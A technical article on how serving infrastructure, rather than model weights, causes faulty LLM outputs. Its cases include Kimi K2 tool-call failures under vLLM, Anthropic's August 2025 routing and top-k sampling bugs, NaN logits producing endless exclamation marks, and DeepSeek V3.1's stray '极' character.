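EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* repackages half of the requests. These average about 4,300 characters, and the longest has more than 36,000. One is a rambling 22-message conversation about whether a picture that anyone can download is still scarce. The model has two tools, one for searching the web and one for fetching pages. Moonshot's service replied in plain text, so the test counts "no call" as the right decision.

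The verifier's first score measures whether a host calls tools on the same requests as Moonshot's service. Let $TP$ be the number of requests on which both make a call, $FP$ the number on which only the host does, and $FN$ the number on which only Moonshot's service does. The score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Even a perfect copy of Moonshot's service would score below 100 percent, because the test samples at a temperature of 1 and the model sometimes varies in whether it calls a tool for the same request. Suppose 1,000 requests always lead to a call and another 600 do half the time. Two runs on the same healthy server would both make a call on about 1,150 requests, and each would make about 150 calls that the other didn't, which gives an $F_1$ of 0.88. Moonshot accepts a score of 80 percent for the September 2025 version of Kimi K2 and 73 percent for Kimi K2 Thinking, a later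 version that reasons before it answers.

The other score, schema accuracy, is the share of a host's calls that fit the tool's schema. Neither score measures whether a call was a good one, so a well-formed search for the wrong company would pass.

### Results by host

Moonshot tested Kimi K2 Thinking on 15 November 2025. The model made 1,958 tool calls on Moonshot's standard service, 1,984 on its Turbo service and 1,703 on the host Fireworks AI, and every call fit its schema. Fireworks had perfect schema accuracy despite 13 percent fewer calls than the standard service. Schema accuracy covers only the calls a model makes, so a comparison of hosts also needs the number of calls.

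Moonshot AI widened the test when it released Kimi K2.6. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes six checks, including long mathematics answers that expose rounding and memory bugs. Many, but not all, of the odd results that users had reported came from hosts or users choosing the wrong sampling settings. Moonshot also found widespread differences between its own service and other hosts. It promises a public leaderboard, but the article gives no figures for individual hosts.

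Moonshot measures its competitors against a service it sells, so independent evidence is valuable. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many hosts, began checking every tool call in its traffic in August 2025. According to *Provider Variance* (Clark, 2025), it tests whether each call is valid JSON, names a tool that the request offered, and has arguments that fit the schema. It also records how often each host returns a call when tools are available. Hosts of the same model differed in both accuracy and frequency by much more than standard benchmarks suggested. OpenRouter adjusted for large customers and schema complexity, but it published only samples of the data, in a post that announced a product for choosing better hosts.

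The weights may also differ between hosts, since a host may compress them to save memory. Compression doesn't have to hurt performance much. Clark mentions that DeepInfra was the only host to run DeepSeek 3.1 in a 4-bit format, and its benchmark score was close to the others'.

### A prompt with no opening for the reply

In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer working from a single published copy of Kimi K2 traces the 218 calls to three software faults.

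The first fault removed the marker that opens the assistant's turn. A chat template adds this marker at the end of the prompt when the serving program turns on the `add_generation_prompt` setting. Kimi's code accepted the setting only through a catch-all for extra parameters. For security reasons, vLLM passes on only the parameters that a template function declares explicitly, so it dropped the setting without an error.

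The model therefore received a prompt that ended right after the user's message, and it continued the conversation as unstructured text. The interface labeled these responses as normal finishes. The first vLLM run had 3,705 normal finishes, compared with 2,679 on Moonshot's service. The difference of 1,026 is almost exactly the number of missing calls.

To find the cause, the engineer built the prompt outside vLLM with Kimi's own function and sent the finished text to a lower-level interface that applies no template. Most of the failures disappeared. Moonshot then named the setting explicitly in the model's configuration files, and the engineer submitted a change to vLLM so that other models with the same catch-all wouldn't lose the setting.

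### A list where the template expected text

When Kimi K2 calls a tool without also writing to the user, the text part of its message is empty. vLLM converts message text into a list of items for its own internal use. Kimi's template expected plain text, and when it received a list it printed the list's code into the prompt:

```
[{'type': 'text', 'text': ''}]
```

On the next turn, this line appeared in the model's earlier reply, just before the tool call. Moonshot changed the template to handle both text and lists.

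In *Function calling always outputs the ... tags*, Hugging Face user CaryH posted a log that shows the effect of such a line. CaryH ran Kimi K2 on an earlier version of vLLM with a script that asked it to find a file called `test.json`, read it, and rewrite it if it wasn't valid JSON. The first call, to list the files, worked. In its second response, the model wrapped an ordinary sentence to the user in the same kind of list code. It then wrote a call to read `test.json` with the right tool and file name, but put the closing marker for a call where the opening marker belonged. vLLM returned everything as text with an empty list of calls, so the script stopped as if the task were finished.

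The log doesn't include the prompt as the model received it. But list code has no purpose in a reply to a user, and it most likely came from the template, which would have printed the model's first reply in that form. The wrong marker may have come from the template too, though that is less certain.

CaryH also posted a log of the behaviour that the script should have produced. In that log, every tool call ran, and the model replaced the file's content, `123`, with `{"number": 123}` on the grounds that `123` wasn't valid JSON. This was a reasoning error, because a bare number is valid JSON. The broken run had made no reasoning errors by the time it stopped.

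### A valid call under the wrong ID

Kimi K2 labels each tool call with an ID such as `functions.search:2`, which contains the tool's name and a running number. vLLM's parser extracted the name by splitting the ID at the full stop and then at the colon. The model sometimes wrote `search:2` instead. Without a full stop to split at, the parser hit an internal error and discarded the whole call, even though it contained the tool's name and arguments.

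The model had usually copied the short form from earlier in the conversation. If a developer imports a history with IDs such as `search:0` from another system, Kimi K2 tends to generate similar ones. Moonshot's service prevents this by renaming every old ID before passing the history to the model, and Moonshot recommends that other hosts do the same. The engineer also proposed a more tolerant parser. Repairing the two prompt faults had already made the short IDs much rarer.

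### Before and after the repairs

| | Moonshot's service | vLLM before | vLLM after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 1,286 | 248 | 1,325 |
| Calls that passed validation | 1,286 | 218 | 1,007 |
| Calls that failed validation | 0 | 30 | 318 |
| Share that passed | 100% | 88% | 76% |

The post's text gives slightly different figures for the last run, 971 valid calls and 316 errors. Each pair adds up to a plausible total, so the two pairs may come from different runs. By either count, valid calls more than quadrupled.

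The final $F_1$ was 83.57 percent, above Moonshot's threshold. The published precision and recall imply that about 1,086 of vLLM's 1,325 calls were on requests where Moonshot's service also made one. vLLM made about 239 extra calls and missed about 188.

Schema accuracy fell from 88 to 76 percent, so an operator watching only that number would have thought the repairs made things worse. Among the remaining errors, the engineer found calls to tools that the current request didn't offer, such as an image generator that appeared earlier in the conversation. Before the repairs, the model rarely got far enough to make this mistake.

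Moonshot's service blocks such calls with a component named the Enforcer, which uses constrained decoding to allow only the tools in the request. Its perfect record therefore depends on the Enforcer and the renaming of IDs as well as the weights. Without the Enforcer, the model does call tools that aren't in the request, which looks more like a mistake by the model than a fault in how it is served.

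### How far the recovery shows that reasoning was intact

The two vLLM runs used the same Kimi K2 weights and the same 4,000 requests. About 800 tool calls reappeared after Moonshot corrected the chat template and its configuration. A lack of ability can't explain why they were missing, and with this many requests, neither can chance. This is much stronger evidence than users could gather on Claude Opus 4.8, where switching models or shortening the context changed several things at once.

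It is evidence about what the weights can do, however, and two of the three faults changed the model's input. When the prompt lacked the opening marker, the model was continuing a piece of text, and its computation differed from the first token onwards. Those runs probably contained no finished call to recover. The list code is a milder case of the same problem, since the prompt still marked the start of the model's turn but contained a damaged example.

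With the ID fault, by contrast, the raw output contained a usable call, and a better parser could have executed it from the saved text without rerunning the model. The model's reasoning was intact, at least as far as choosing the action.

The measured improvement came from fixing the input, because the more tolerant parser had only been proposed. Running such a parser over the saved outputs of the first run would show how many tool calls the original parser had missed, but the vLLM post doesn't include that count.

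### The same kinds of fault at other hosts

*The Benchmark Gap*, by the host Fireworks AI, describes problems with a later model, Kimi K2.5. Some developers' software sent back earlier messages with an empty value in the field for reasoning text. The template printed that value as the word "none", which then appeared in the model's history, and the model sometimes began to talk about it. Tool calls also became less reliable in long conversations. This is the same kind of fault as the list fault, but in a different field. Fireworks now removes the empty field before building the prompt.

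Fireworks also saw the model end its response partway through its reasoning, before it reached a conclusion or made the tool call. The company gives a rate of roughly one request in a hundred, more as an illustration than a measurement. It now blocks the end marker during reasoning in requests of this kind.

A third problem came from the gateway rather than the model. On launch day, the overloaded gateway returned a success code with an empty body instead of the code for too many requests. Client programs normally retry after the second code but not the first, so users received empty responses. Fireworks has an interest in appearing careful, but here it is admitting faults in its own service. It also reports continuing instability when K2.5 combines reasoning with tools, which it attributes to the model.

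New models seem to go through a period of such faults. OpenRouter's *Auto Exacto* reports that hosts differ most in the first week after a release, and that Kimi K2 took weeks of further work even though Moonshot had code for vLLM and SGLang ready on the first day. Some faults last much longer. In March 2026, a vLLM contributor proposed rewriting the parser for streamed Kimi K2 responses for two reasons. A call to a tool that writes whole files could easily exceed the parser's 8-kilobyte buffer, and tokens leaked between the reasoning and the tool calls. The rewrite raises the buffer limit to 512 kilobytes.

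Other models' tool-call markers also leak into their output. In *DeepSeek API usage reports extremely inflated token counts*, a user of NVIDIA's hosted service reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash sometimes printed the raw marker that opens its tool calls. The user suspects that NVIDIA's software doesn't fully convert DeepSeek's format. That is plausible, but the post includes only the marker, so a malformed call from the model would look the same. The service also reported 878,912 input tokens for 21,864 characters, about 40 tokens per character. The user wonders whether the two problems are linked, but the post doesn't contain enough evidence to tell.

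NVIDIA's *Tool Calling Probe Snapshot for Dynamo 1.2* (2026), which covers the company's serving software, counts parser faults, interface faults and timeouts in one column, and failures from the model's own behaviour, along with unclear cases, in another.

### Fragments of calls written to disk

In all the faults so far, the tool call was lost, but a parser can also execute part of a call. Wu Long's *When Tool Call JSON Leaks Onto Your Filesystem* retells a bug report from a user of the agent program OpenClaw. The user had set up an agent to search the web with Kimi K2.5, and its requests went through OpenRouter to the host DeepInfra. Afterwards, the agent's working folder contained files and directories that nobody had asked for. One directory's name began with `.functions.write:8` and ended with `{"path": "`. Another was named `:mkdir -p `, the start of a shell command.

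Wu Long thinks that the model produced malformed calls, the parser passed on the pieces, and the file-writing tool accepted them as paths. The last two steps must be roughly right, since the files existed, but the first is less certain. `functions.write:8` is a correct Kimi ID, and in a normal call the arguments follow it after a marker. If some program along the route had deleted the markers, a well-formed call would have left similar fragments. Without the raw output from DeepInfra, nobody can tell whether the model's calls were malformed.

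The stray files were easy to delete, but a fragment can do much more harm. Suppose an agent is generating `rm -r /srv/app/cache` to delete a cache, and the call is cut off after `/srv/app`. The shorter command is also valid, and it deletes the whole application. Similarly, a file-saving tool that receives only the first half of a 400-line program may overwrite the working version with it. If the parser dropped either call, the agent could safely retry because the disk would be unchanged. Once the truncated call runs, any retry starts from a damaged state, and the agent may not detect the damage.

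Streaming makes this more likely, because the parser receives the call in pieces and has to detect when it is complete. Wu Long says a call should be either fully parsed and validated or ignored. JSON helps because an object that lacks its closing quotation mark and brace isn't valid, but a parser that adds the missing characters removes that protection. Wu Long also suggests refusing any path that contains quotation marks, braces or line breaks. This would have stopped most of the odd names in the bug report, but not `/srv/app`, which is an ordinary path.

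Silently dropping a broken call creates its own problem, as the invented results from Opus 4.8 showed. The host Groq raises an error instead. In the forum thread *Moonshotai/kimi-k2-instruct-0905 errors with tool calls*, a Groq employee explains that the company's parser now checks more thoroughly for signs of a failed tool call from Kimi K2 and returns an error code when it finds them. The developer's program can then safely resend the request.

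## Anthropic's serving faults of August and September 2025

In August and September 2025, the quality of Claude's answers depended on which of Anthropic's own servers handled a request, much as Kimi K2's reliability depended on which company ran it. Users could not choose the server. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip (Amazon's Trainium, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs) and sells it through its own interface and two cloud services, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the bad answers to three separate faults, all active at once in late August.

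| Fault | Models | Period | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August, with a fix from 4 September | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| TPU misconfiguration that produced stray characters | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25–28 August (Opus models), 25 August–2 September (Sonnet 4) | No figure |
| Compiler fault in selecting the top tokens | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and some Sonnet 4 | From 25 or 26 August until 4 September (Haiku 3.5) or 12 September (Opus 3) | No figure |

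### Short requests on long-context servers

On 5 August, Anthropic's routing software began sending some ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming one-million-token context window. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent many more requests to those servers, and the worst hour was on 31 August.

Routing was "sticky", so if a user's first request went to the wrong server, their follow-ups probably would too. One person could get faulty output repeatedly while a colleague using the same model noticed nothing, and their reports would contradict each other.

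The share of requests also understates how many people were affected. About 30 percent of the Claude Code users who were active in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Even without sticky routing, a constant rate of 1 percent per request would give someone who sent 36 requests about a 30 percent chance of having at least one misrouted. The fault was much rarer on the cloud services, peaking at 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and staying below 0.0004 percent on Vertex AI.

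Anthropic doesn't explain why the long-context servers gave worse answers. One possible reason is that extending a context window can change how the network represents the position of every token, which may slightly reduce accuracy on short texts. If so, the model reasoned worse on those servers and may never have reached a right answer that could then be corrupted during output.

### Thai and Chinese characters in English answers

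The second fault produced visibly broken output. On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a misconfiguration to the TPU servers behind its own interface. A speed optimization then occasionally gave a high probability to a token that rarely belonged there. A few people who asked a question in English saw "สวัสดี", Thai for "hello", in the middle of the reply. In code, the fault caused obvious syntax errors.

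Anthropic rolled the change back on 2 September. Bedrock and Vertex AI never had the problem, so the cause was not in the weights. The weights may, however, be the cause of the stray Chinese character that DeepSeek V3.1 puts into otherwise correct code.

It is less clear how close the right token came to being chosen, because Anthropic places the error in token generation but doesn't specify whether the optimization damaged the logits or a later step. Bad reasoning is a poor explanation for a Thai greeting in a reply to an unrelated English question. Saved probabilities from an affected reply would show whether the expected English word ranked second.

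### How the most probable token disappeared

The compiler fault is the clearest example so far of a model computing the right token and then losing it. It arose in a step that normally keeps nonsense out of the output. Claude uses nucleus sampling, which Anthropic calls top-p sampling, typically with a threshold of 0.99 or 0.999.

The software has to sort the tokens by probability to find the top ones that together reach the threshold, which takes a lot of computation. Claude is too large for one chip, so it runs on tens of chips or more, and the probabilities are spread across them. The top-k operation saves time by finding only the $k$ most probable tokens. Anthropic used an approximate version that was even faster.

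One common way to approximate top-k is to divide the list into groups, take the most probable token from each, and sort only those. This can drop a fairly probable token if its group contains a more probable one, but it always keeps the most probable token in the whole list. Anthropic accepted the approximation believing that any errors would affect the least probable tokens.

Suppose that three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. After the selection, the software rescales whatever is left so that it adds up to 1:

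| Token | Model's probability | After a harmless approximation | After the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.667 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.333 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 0.25 |

The harmless approximation drops C, leaving A twice as likely as B. The fault drops A instead, so the remaining probabilities are divided by their total of 0.4, which raises B to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 and C to 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. Token A should have appeared in six draws out of ten, but now it can't appear. Greedy decoding doesn't help, because it picks the most likely token left on the list, which is now B.

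The damage grows with the model's confidence. The rescaling works as in constrained decoding, so if the lost token had probability $p_1$, the software divides every other probability by $1 - p_1$. In the example, this multiplies B and C by 2.5. If the model instead gives a closing bracket a probability of 0.98 and two wrong characters 0.015 and 0.005, losing the bracket multiplies the other two by 50, and they also end up at 0.75 and 0.25. A character that should have appeared about once in 67 draws now appears in three out of four. Because the rescaled numbers are the same in both cases, a log that saved only these would not show how confident the model had been. A fault like this does most harm in code and tool calls, which contain many places with only one acceptable next token.

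### Two bugs, one hiding the other

Anthropic had already seen a similar fault in December 2024, when its TPU servers occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. That fault had a different cause, a mismatch in numerical precision.

Claude's software computed the probabilities in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits and that made greedy runs diverge in Yuan and colleagues' tests. The part of the TPU that handles these calculations works natively in 32 bits, and a setting that is on by default lets XLA, the compiler that turns Anthropic's code into TPU instructions, switch some operations to 32 bits for speed. As a result, two operations that should have agreed on the most probable token used slightly different numbers.

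An invented example shows how a token can fall into that gap. Suppose the most probable token has a probability of 0.599 in 32 bits, which bfloat16 rounds to about 0.5977. One operation finds the highest probability and sets the threshold at 0.599. The next operation keeps only tokens that reach the threshold, but it uses the rounded values, so it discards the most probable token.

In December, Anthropic added a workaround for temperature zero. In August 2025, its engineers traced the loss to the compiler setting and rewrote the sampling code to fix the precision problem. They then removed the workaround, believing it was no longer needed.

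But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in the compiler's handling of approximate top-k. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the operation sometimes returned completely wrong results, which could leave out the most probable token. Repairing the precision mismatch that caused the losses of December 2024 exposed this bug, which affected users in August 2025.

The bug depended partly on batch size, which varies with how busy a server is, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next for no apparent reason. The results also changed with the operations that ran before or after top-k, and with whether debugging tools were on. A compiler often combines neighbouring operations, so adding an instruction to print an intermediate value can change the machine code it produces. Trying to observe the bug could therefore make it disappear. The same code gave the right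 answer on ordinary processors.

Anthropic confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5 and found complaints about Opus 3 that fit it. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled the change back there too. It also replaced approximate top-k with the exact operation and did more of the calculation in 32-bit precision. The exact operation had once been too slow, but Anthropic found that the slowdown was now small.

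The evidence about the mechanism is good because Anthropic's engineers reproduced the bug in a short program, which they gave to the compiler team. It doesn't show how badly any one reply was damaged. After a wrong token, the model may correct itself or build on the mistake, and either way the reasoning has changed too.

### Why the evaluations missed it

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until late in the month. It normally tests a change with benchmarks, safety evaluations, speed measurements and spot checks, and releases it to a small group of users first. None of these steps caught the problems users were reporting.

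According to Anthropic, its evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Most benchmarks score the final answer, so a mathematics solution with a stray Thai word in the third line still gets full marks if the final number is right, even though a user would notice the word immediately.

Noise was another reason. Suppose Sonnet 4 answers 80 percent of a benchmark's questions correctly on the right servers and only 30 percent on the wrong ones, a far worse drop than anyone has reported. If 0.8 percent of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall score falls by 0.4 points. On a 500-question benchmark, chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.8 points. Detecting a 0.4-point drop reliably would take around 160,000 questions in each of two runs.

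In the worst hour, the same assumptions give a drop of 8 points, which a 500-question test would probably have revealed. But the test would have had to go through the live service at that hour, because a benchmark run on a correctly configured server can't detect a routing fault.

Anthropic's privacy rules also limited what engineers could read, especially in conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, so engineers had few examples to reproduce. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately linked them to that day's load-balancing change, because the change was routine.

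Anthropic identified the faults gradually. Its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two resolved bugs on 9 September, whose dates and models match the routing fault and the top-k fault, and said that Anthropic was still investigating complaints about Opus 4.1. The postmortem of 17 September lists Opus 4.1 among the models that had produced stray characters, a fault that Anthropic had fixed with a rollback on 2 September. Either Anthropic left this fault out of the earlier notice, or it had not yet connected the fault with those complaints.

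Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. This should catch a Thai greeting in an English reply, but it would miss a wrong English word or a misplaced bracket. Anthropic also developed evaluations that are better at telling a working implementation from a broken one, and promised to run quality checks continuously on the live service. Of these measures, the continuous checks are the most likely to catch another routing error. A direct test for top-k would run the approximate and exact operations on the same probabilities, at many batch sizes, and compare the first token on each list. This test needs no benchmark questions, and a single mismatch would be enough to trigger an alert.

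### Endless exclamation marks from invalid logits

The top-k fault discarded valid numbers. In another kind of numerical fault, the numbers themselves become meaningless, and some open models then output exclamation marks until they reach the token limit.

Computers mark the result of an impossible calculation, such as zero divided by zero, as NaN ("not a number"). Any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN. The softmax denominator adds up a term for every token, so one NaN logit makes all the probabilities NaN.

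viplismism (2026), in *FP8, KV Cache Quantization, and the "!!!!" Bug*, explains why the result is so often the same character. To find the highest logit, the software starts with token 0 and moves on only when it finds a higher score. Every comparison with NaN is false. If all the logits are NaN, the search therefore never leaves token 0, which in the vocabulary of the Qwen models is "!". The order of the vocabulary is an accident of history, since its designers began with the printable characters and "!" comes first among them. A model with another token in that position would repeat that token instead.

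viplismism blames a compressed format for the server's working memory. The server set the scale of that format on the first request and never adjusted it, so larger values in later requests no longer fit. This account is plausible, but it is a reconstruction, and the last step from invalid logits to token 0 doesn't depend on it.

A user's bug report links invalid numbers to the exclamation marks more directly. In *RuntimeError*, VMoorjani ran the example code for an open reasoning model and got an error message that the probabilities contained an infinite, invalid or negative number. When VMoorjani switched from random sampling to greedy decoding, the error disappeared and the model produced "ivate!!!!!!!!Le" before reaching a limit of ten tokens. Random sampling needs valid probabilities and stops without them. Greedy decoding only looks for a maximum, so it returns a token even when the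 numbers are invalid, and no error is reported.

The fragments at each end suggest that the logits were valid at some steps. VMoorjani suspects the mismatch between the 151,936 entries in the model's vocabulary table and the 151,669 tokens its tokeniser uses. The mismatch is probably harmless, because developers often pad such tables to a round size to make them faster, and 151,936 is a multiple of 128.

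The *GPTQ* page of Qwen's documentation lists a similar problem as a known issue. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, compressed to 4 bits, could generate only exclamation marks when vLLM ran it on several GPUs. Running the same compressed model on one GPU, or through Hugging Face's software, avoided the problem. The compressed weights can produce normal text, so something in the multi-GPU setup must have contributed, though Qwen doesn't give a cause.

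In an earlier report about an uncompressed version of the model, andylzming (2024), in *[Bug]: 使用 Xinference vLLM 启动 qwen2.5-32b-instruct 推理结果都是感叹号*, a Qwen maintainer suggested turning off custom code that adds up partial results from several GPUs. An error in that sum could corrupt every logit, but andylzming never confirmed using more than one GPU, and the report ends without a diagnosis.

These outputs resemble the repetition loops of small reasoning models, but the usual remedies would fail. A copying loop has valid logits, with one token scoring far above the others, so a higher temperature or a repetition penalty can end it. Here the logits are NaN, and dividing them by a temperature or subtracting a penalty leaves them NaN. The end marker's score is also invalid, so the reply can't finish on its own.

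Exclamation marks alone don't prove that the logits were invalid. If a bug set all the logits to zero, greedy decoding might also pick the first token in the list. Random sampling would distinguish the two cases, because equal logits would produce a jumble of unrelated tokens and invalid ones would raise an error. Qwen also lists a 72-billion-parameter model that runs past where it should stop and then repeats a character, a phrase or whole paragraphs, though its logits may be valid.

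### Sampling faults at OpenAI

ChatGPT failed much more conspicuously on 20 February 2024, when it began to answer in gibberish. One reply, quoted in PopSci's *ChatGPT has been generating bizarre nonsense (more than usual)* (2024), included the phrase "grasp-turn-tooth over a mind-ocean jello type". According to OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), an optimization had introduced a bug in the step that chooses tokens. The low-level programs that run the model gave incorrect results on certain GPU configurations.

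OpenAI identified the problem seven minutes after it opened the incident. Anthropic's compiler bug also depended on the details of the hardware and software, but most of Claude's text remained readable. An occasional wrong word can pass for an ordinary mistake, so it is harder to notice than constant nonsense, which is obvious without a benchmark.

In autumn 2025, OpenAI faced quieter complaints that Codex, its coding agent, had become worse around the launch of the model GPT-5-Codex on 15 September. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes the Codex team's investigation, which found no single large cause but confirmed one sampling fault. A subtle bug in the team's constrained decoding produced token sequences unlike those the model had learned from, and the model then sometimes switched languages in the middle of its final answer. Tibo estimates that this affected fewer than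 0.25 percent of sessions.

The published example explains in English where a program calls a certain function, but its last sentence is in Korean. That sentence is a sensible conclusion, advising the user to change the one remaining caller so that it runs the underlying command directly. Unlike a Thai greeting in an unrelated answer, it follows from the text before it. This is fair evidence that the reasoning was intact, although nobody has published the token probabilities from that session.

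The Codex team also found some smaller problems. Certain older hardware performed slightly worse in tests, so the team removed it. Repeatedly summarizing a long conversation lowered the model's accuracy. Two extra line breaks had crept into the model's input around the tool descriptions over several months, but they made no difference. A new feedback command let engineers trace a complaint to the exact machine that produced the reply, which would have helped Anthropic's engineers in August.

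### April 2026: similar complaints, worse reasoning

In March and April 2026, users again reported that Claude had become worse. As in the previous summer, Anthropic at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation, and its evaluations didn't reproduce the problem. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the decline to three changes in its products, mainly Claude Code. The interface and the servers that ran the model were working properly this time.

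On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long reasoning could make the program appear frozen. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 then reasoned less before answering. The models never computed some of the better answers that users missed, so fixing a parser or sampler could not have recovered them. Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April.

The change in effort was deliberate. Anthropic expected it to reduce the model's intelligence slightly in return for speed, announced it inside the product, and later called it the wrong tradeoff. This complicates the company's statement, made in both years, that it does not degrade its models on purpose. In 2025 it added that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

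The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude Code was supposed to delete old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for more than an hour. Instead it deleted the reasoning again on every later turn and kept only the most recent block. If a user sent a message while the model was partway through a series of tool calls, it deleted the reasoning behind those calls too. The model's context still contained its edits but not the reasons for them, so it became forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools.

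Here the model repeated actions because it lacked the information it needed to move on, not because of a copying loop, which can cause the same symptom. Deleting old reasoning did harm in Claude Code because the model was still in the middle of the work that the reasoning explained. Deletion is not always harmful, since DeepSeek-V3.1's template removes reasoning from earlier turns by design. The deletions in Claude Code also made the servers reprocess more of the conversation, which Anthropic thinks is why some users reached their usage limits sooner. Two unrelated experiments had hidden the bug from Anthropic's own staff, and the company released a fix on 10 April.

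The third change was an instruction to make Opus 4.7 less wordy. Anthropic told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, at most 100 in its final reply. Anthropic had seen no loss of quality in several weeks of internal testing. After the release on 16 April, it ran a wider set of evaluations while removing lines from the prompt one at a time. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

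## DeepSeek V3.1: a stray Chinese character inside correct code

In August 2025, users of DeepSeek V3.1 began to find the Chinese character 极 ("extreme") inside otherwise correct code. For example, `time.Second`, Go's name for a duration of one second, came out as `time.Se极`, and `V1` became `V极`. Users saw the error from many hosting providers, whereas the stray Thai and Chinese characters in Claude's answers that month came from the configuration of Anthropic's own servers.

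The character broke programs, JSON data and academic writing, according to Efficient Ops' *Why DeepSeek V3.1 Randomly Inserts the Chinese Character “极”*, a summary of the early reports. In *Deepseek3.1 bugs*, a user of the code editor Cursor describes it appearing in file paths when the agent edited an existing file. How soon anyone notices depends on where the character appears. Go allows Chinese letters in names, so the compiler accepts `time.Se极` as a name and then reports that it is undefined. Inside a text string, such as a path or a version label, the character is legal, so the program compiles and goes wrong later.

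Replacing one word repairs the code, which is good evidence that the model had determined what to write. Choosing the replacement takes a little judgement because Go's time library also contains `time.September`, but a program that sets a timer wouldn't need a month. In the Cursor case, the correct path was probably already in the context, since the file existed.

### The wrong token scored highest

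Developers reproduced both errors with settings that allowed only the top-scoring token, which rules out random sampling as the cause. The character must therefore have had the highest logit at that step, unless the sampler lost the best token, as Anthropic's did. In that case, the faulty sampler would have had to select the same character at several hosts.

Ordinary language switching shows a similar pattern. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) tested Qwen3-8B on prompts chosen to provoke switching, and looked at points where the candidates included a token in a different language from the previous one. The wrong-language token ranked first 56.74 percent of the time, and greedy decoding would have chosen it in those cases. A token in the right language was in the top three 99.29 percent of the time. If V3.1 behaved the same way, the token that would have continued "Second" correctly ranked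 close behind 极.

The paper's remedy is to mask tokens from unwanted languages. This would only partly fix V3.1, because users also saw the English word "extreme" in the same odd places.

*SASFT* (2025) found that Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-3 also switch to Chinese unexpectedly, most often in Thai and Arabic answers. A switch of language can preserve the meaning, as in the Codex answer that ended with a sensible Korean sentence, but DeepSeek's 极 doesn't translate any part of "Second".

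### Rare on DeepSeek's service, common elsewhere

Developers first noticed the character on third-party platforms such as Volcano Engine and Chutes, according to IT Services Circle's *Why DeepSeek V3.1 Keeps Spitting the ‘Extreme’ Token*. Reports from Tencent's CodeBuddy and DeepSeek's official interface followed. Efficient Ops adds that the character appeared less often in DeepSeek's own playground. Neither summary gives counts, and the difference may be due to people using the hosts for different work.

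If the difference is real, it suggests that the serving stack was at fault, as it did for Kimi K2. The weights probably mattered too. If exact calculation gave the right token a logit of 20.0 and 极 a logit of 19.8, a host whose errors lowered the first by 0.1 and raised the second by 0.2 would output 极, even with greedy decoding. If 极 had started at 8.0, the errors would have to add up to more than 12. Errors that large would normally wreck the rest of the text too, but the code around the character was correct. So either 极 was already near the top in the weights, or the hosts' errors all happened to favour that one character, which seems less likely.

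### The token-number argument

People discussing the bug early on pointed out that 极 is token 2577 in DeepSeek's vocabulary and the ellipsis is token 2576. Efficient Ops cites this as support for the idea that the model learned a shortcut in which it picks the neighbouring token by mistake.

Neighbouring token numbers have very little significance in the network. It computes each token's score from that token's own vector and constant, and nothing in training makes token 2576 resemble token 2577. A program could confuse the two through an off-by-one error, but that would garble all the other words too. It would also put 极 where an ellipsis should be, and no ellipsis belongs after "Se" in `time.Second`.

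The other stray tokens are an even bigger problem for the argument. IT Services Circle lists all three with their numbers:

| Token | Number |
|---|---|
| … (the supposed neighbour) | 2576 |
| 极 (simplified Chinese) | 2577 |
| extreme (English) | 15075 |
| 極 (traditional Chinese) | 16411 |

The title of a thread on V3.1's Hugging Face page also includes both the character and "extreme", so other users had noticed the same group of tokens. The three stray tokens are more than a thousand places apart in the vocabulary and share only their meaning.

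The tokens' shared meaning is probably the most useful clue in this case. Each logit depends on how well a token's vector $w_i$ matches the network's final vector $h$. Words with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors, so a single error that pushes $h$ towards "extreme" would raise all three scores together. Neither a faulty detokeniser nor random noise in the logits would selectively affect synonyms in two languages, so the error most likely arose inside the network, before the final scores.

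An engineer with access to the weights could check this by finding the direction in the internal vectors that represents "extreme", subtracting it, and seeing whether the model then outputs "Second". *Qwen-Scope* (2026) applies this kind of test to ordinary switches into Chinese. It measures a Chinese-language feature around the first Chinese token, then weakens the feature and counts the switches again.

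Another version of the shortcut explanation, in which token numbers play no role, is harder to rule out. The model may have learned a false association between certain code contexts and the idea of "extreme". That would fit the three synonyms, but it mostly restates the fault. Efficient Ops also reports that 极 became more frequent once it had appeared. Copying from the context would cause this increase regardless of what produced the first 极, so the increase doesn't favour any of the explanations.

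### Contaminated training data

IT Services Circle reports a more specific idea from the AI researcher Huang Zhewei, who had seen DeepSeek-R1-0528, an earlier reasoning model, end long repetitive outputs with 极. He suspects that DeepSeek's data cleaning failed to remove text about 极长 ("extremely long") arrays, and that later training taught the model to use 极 as a way to stop.

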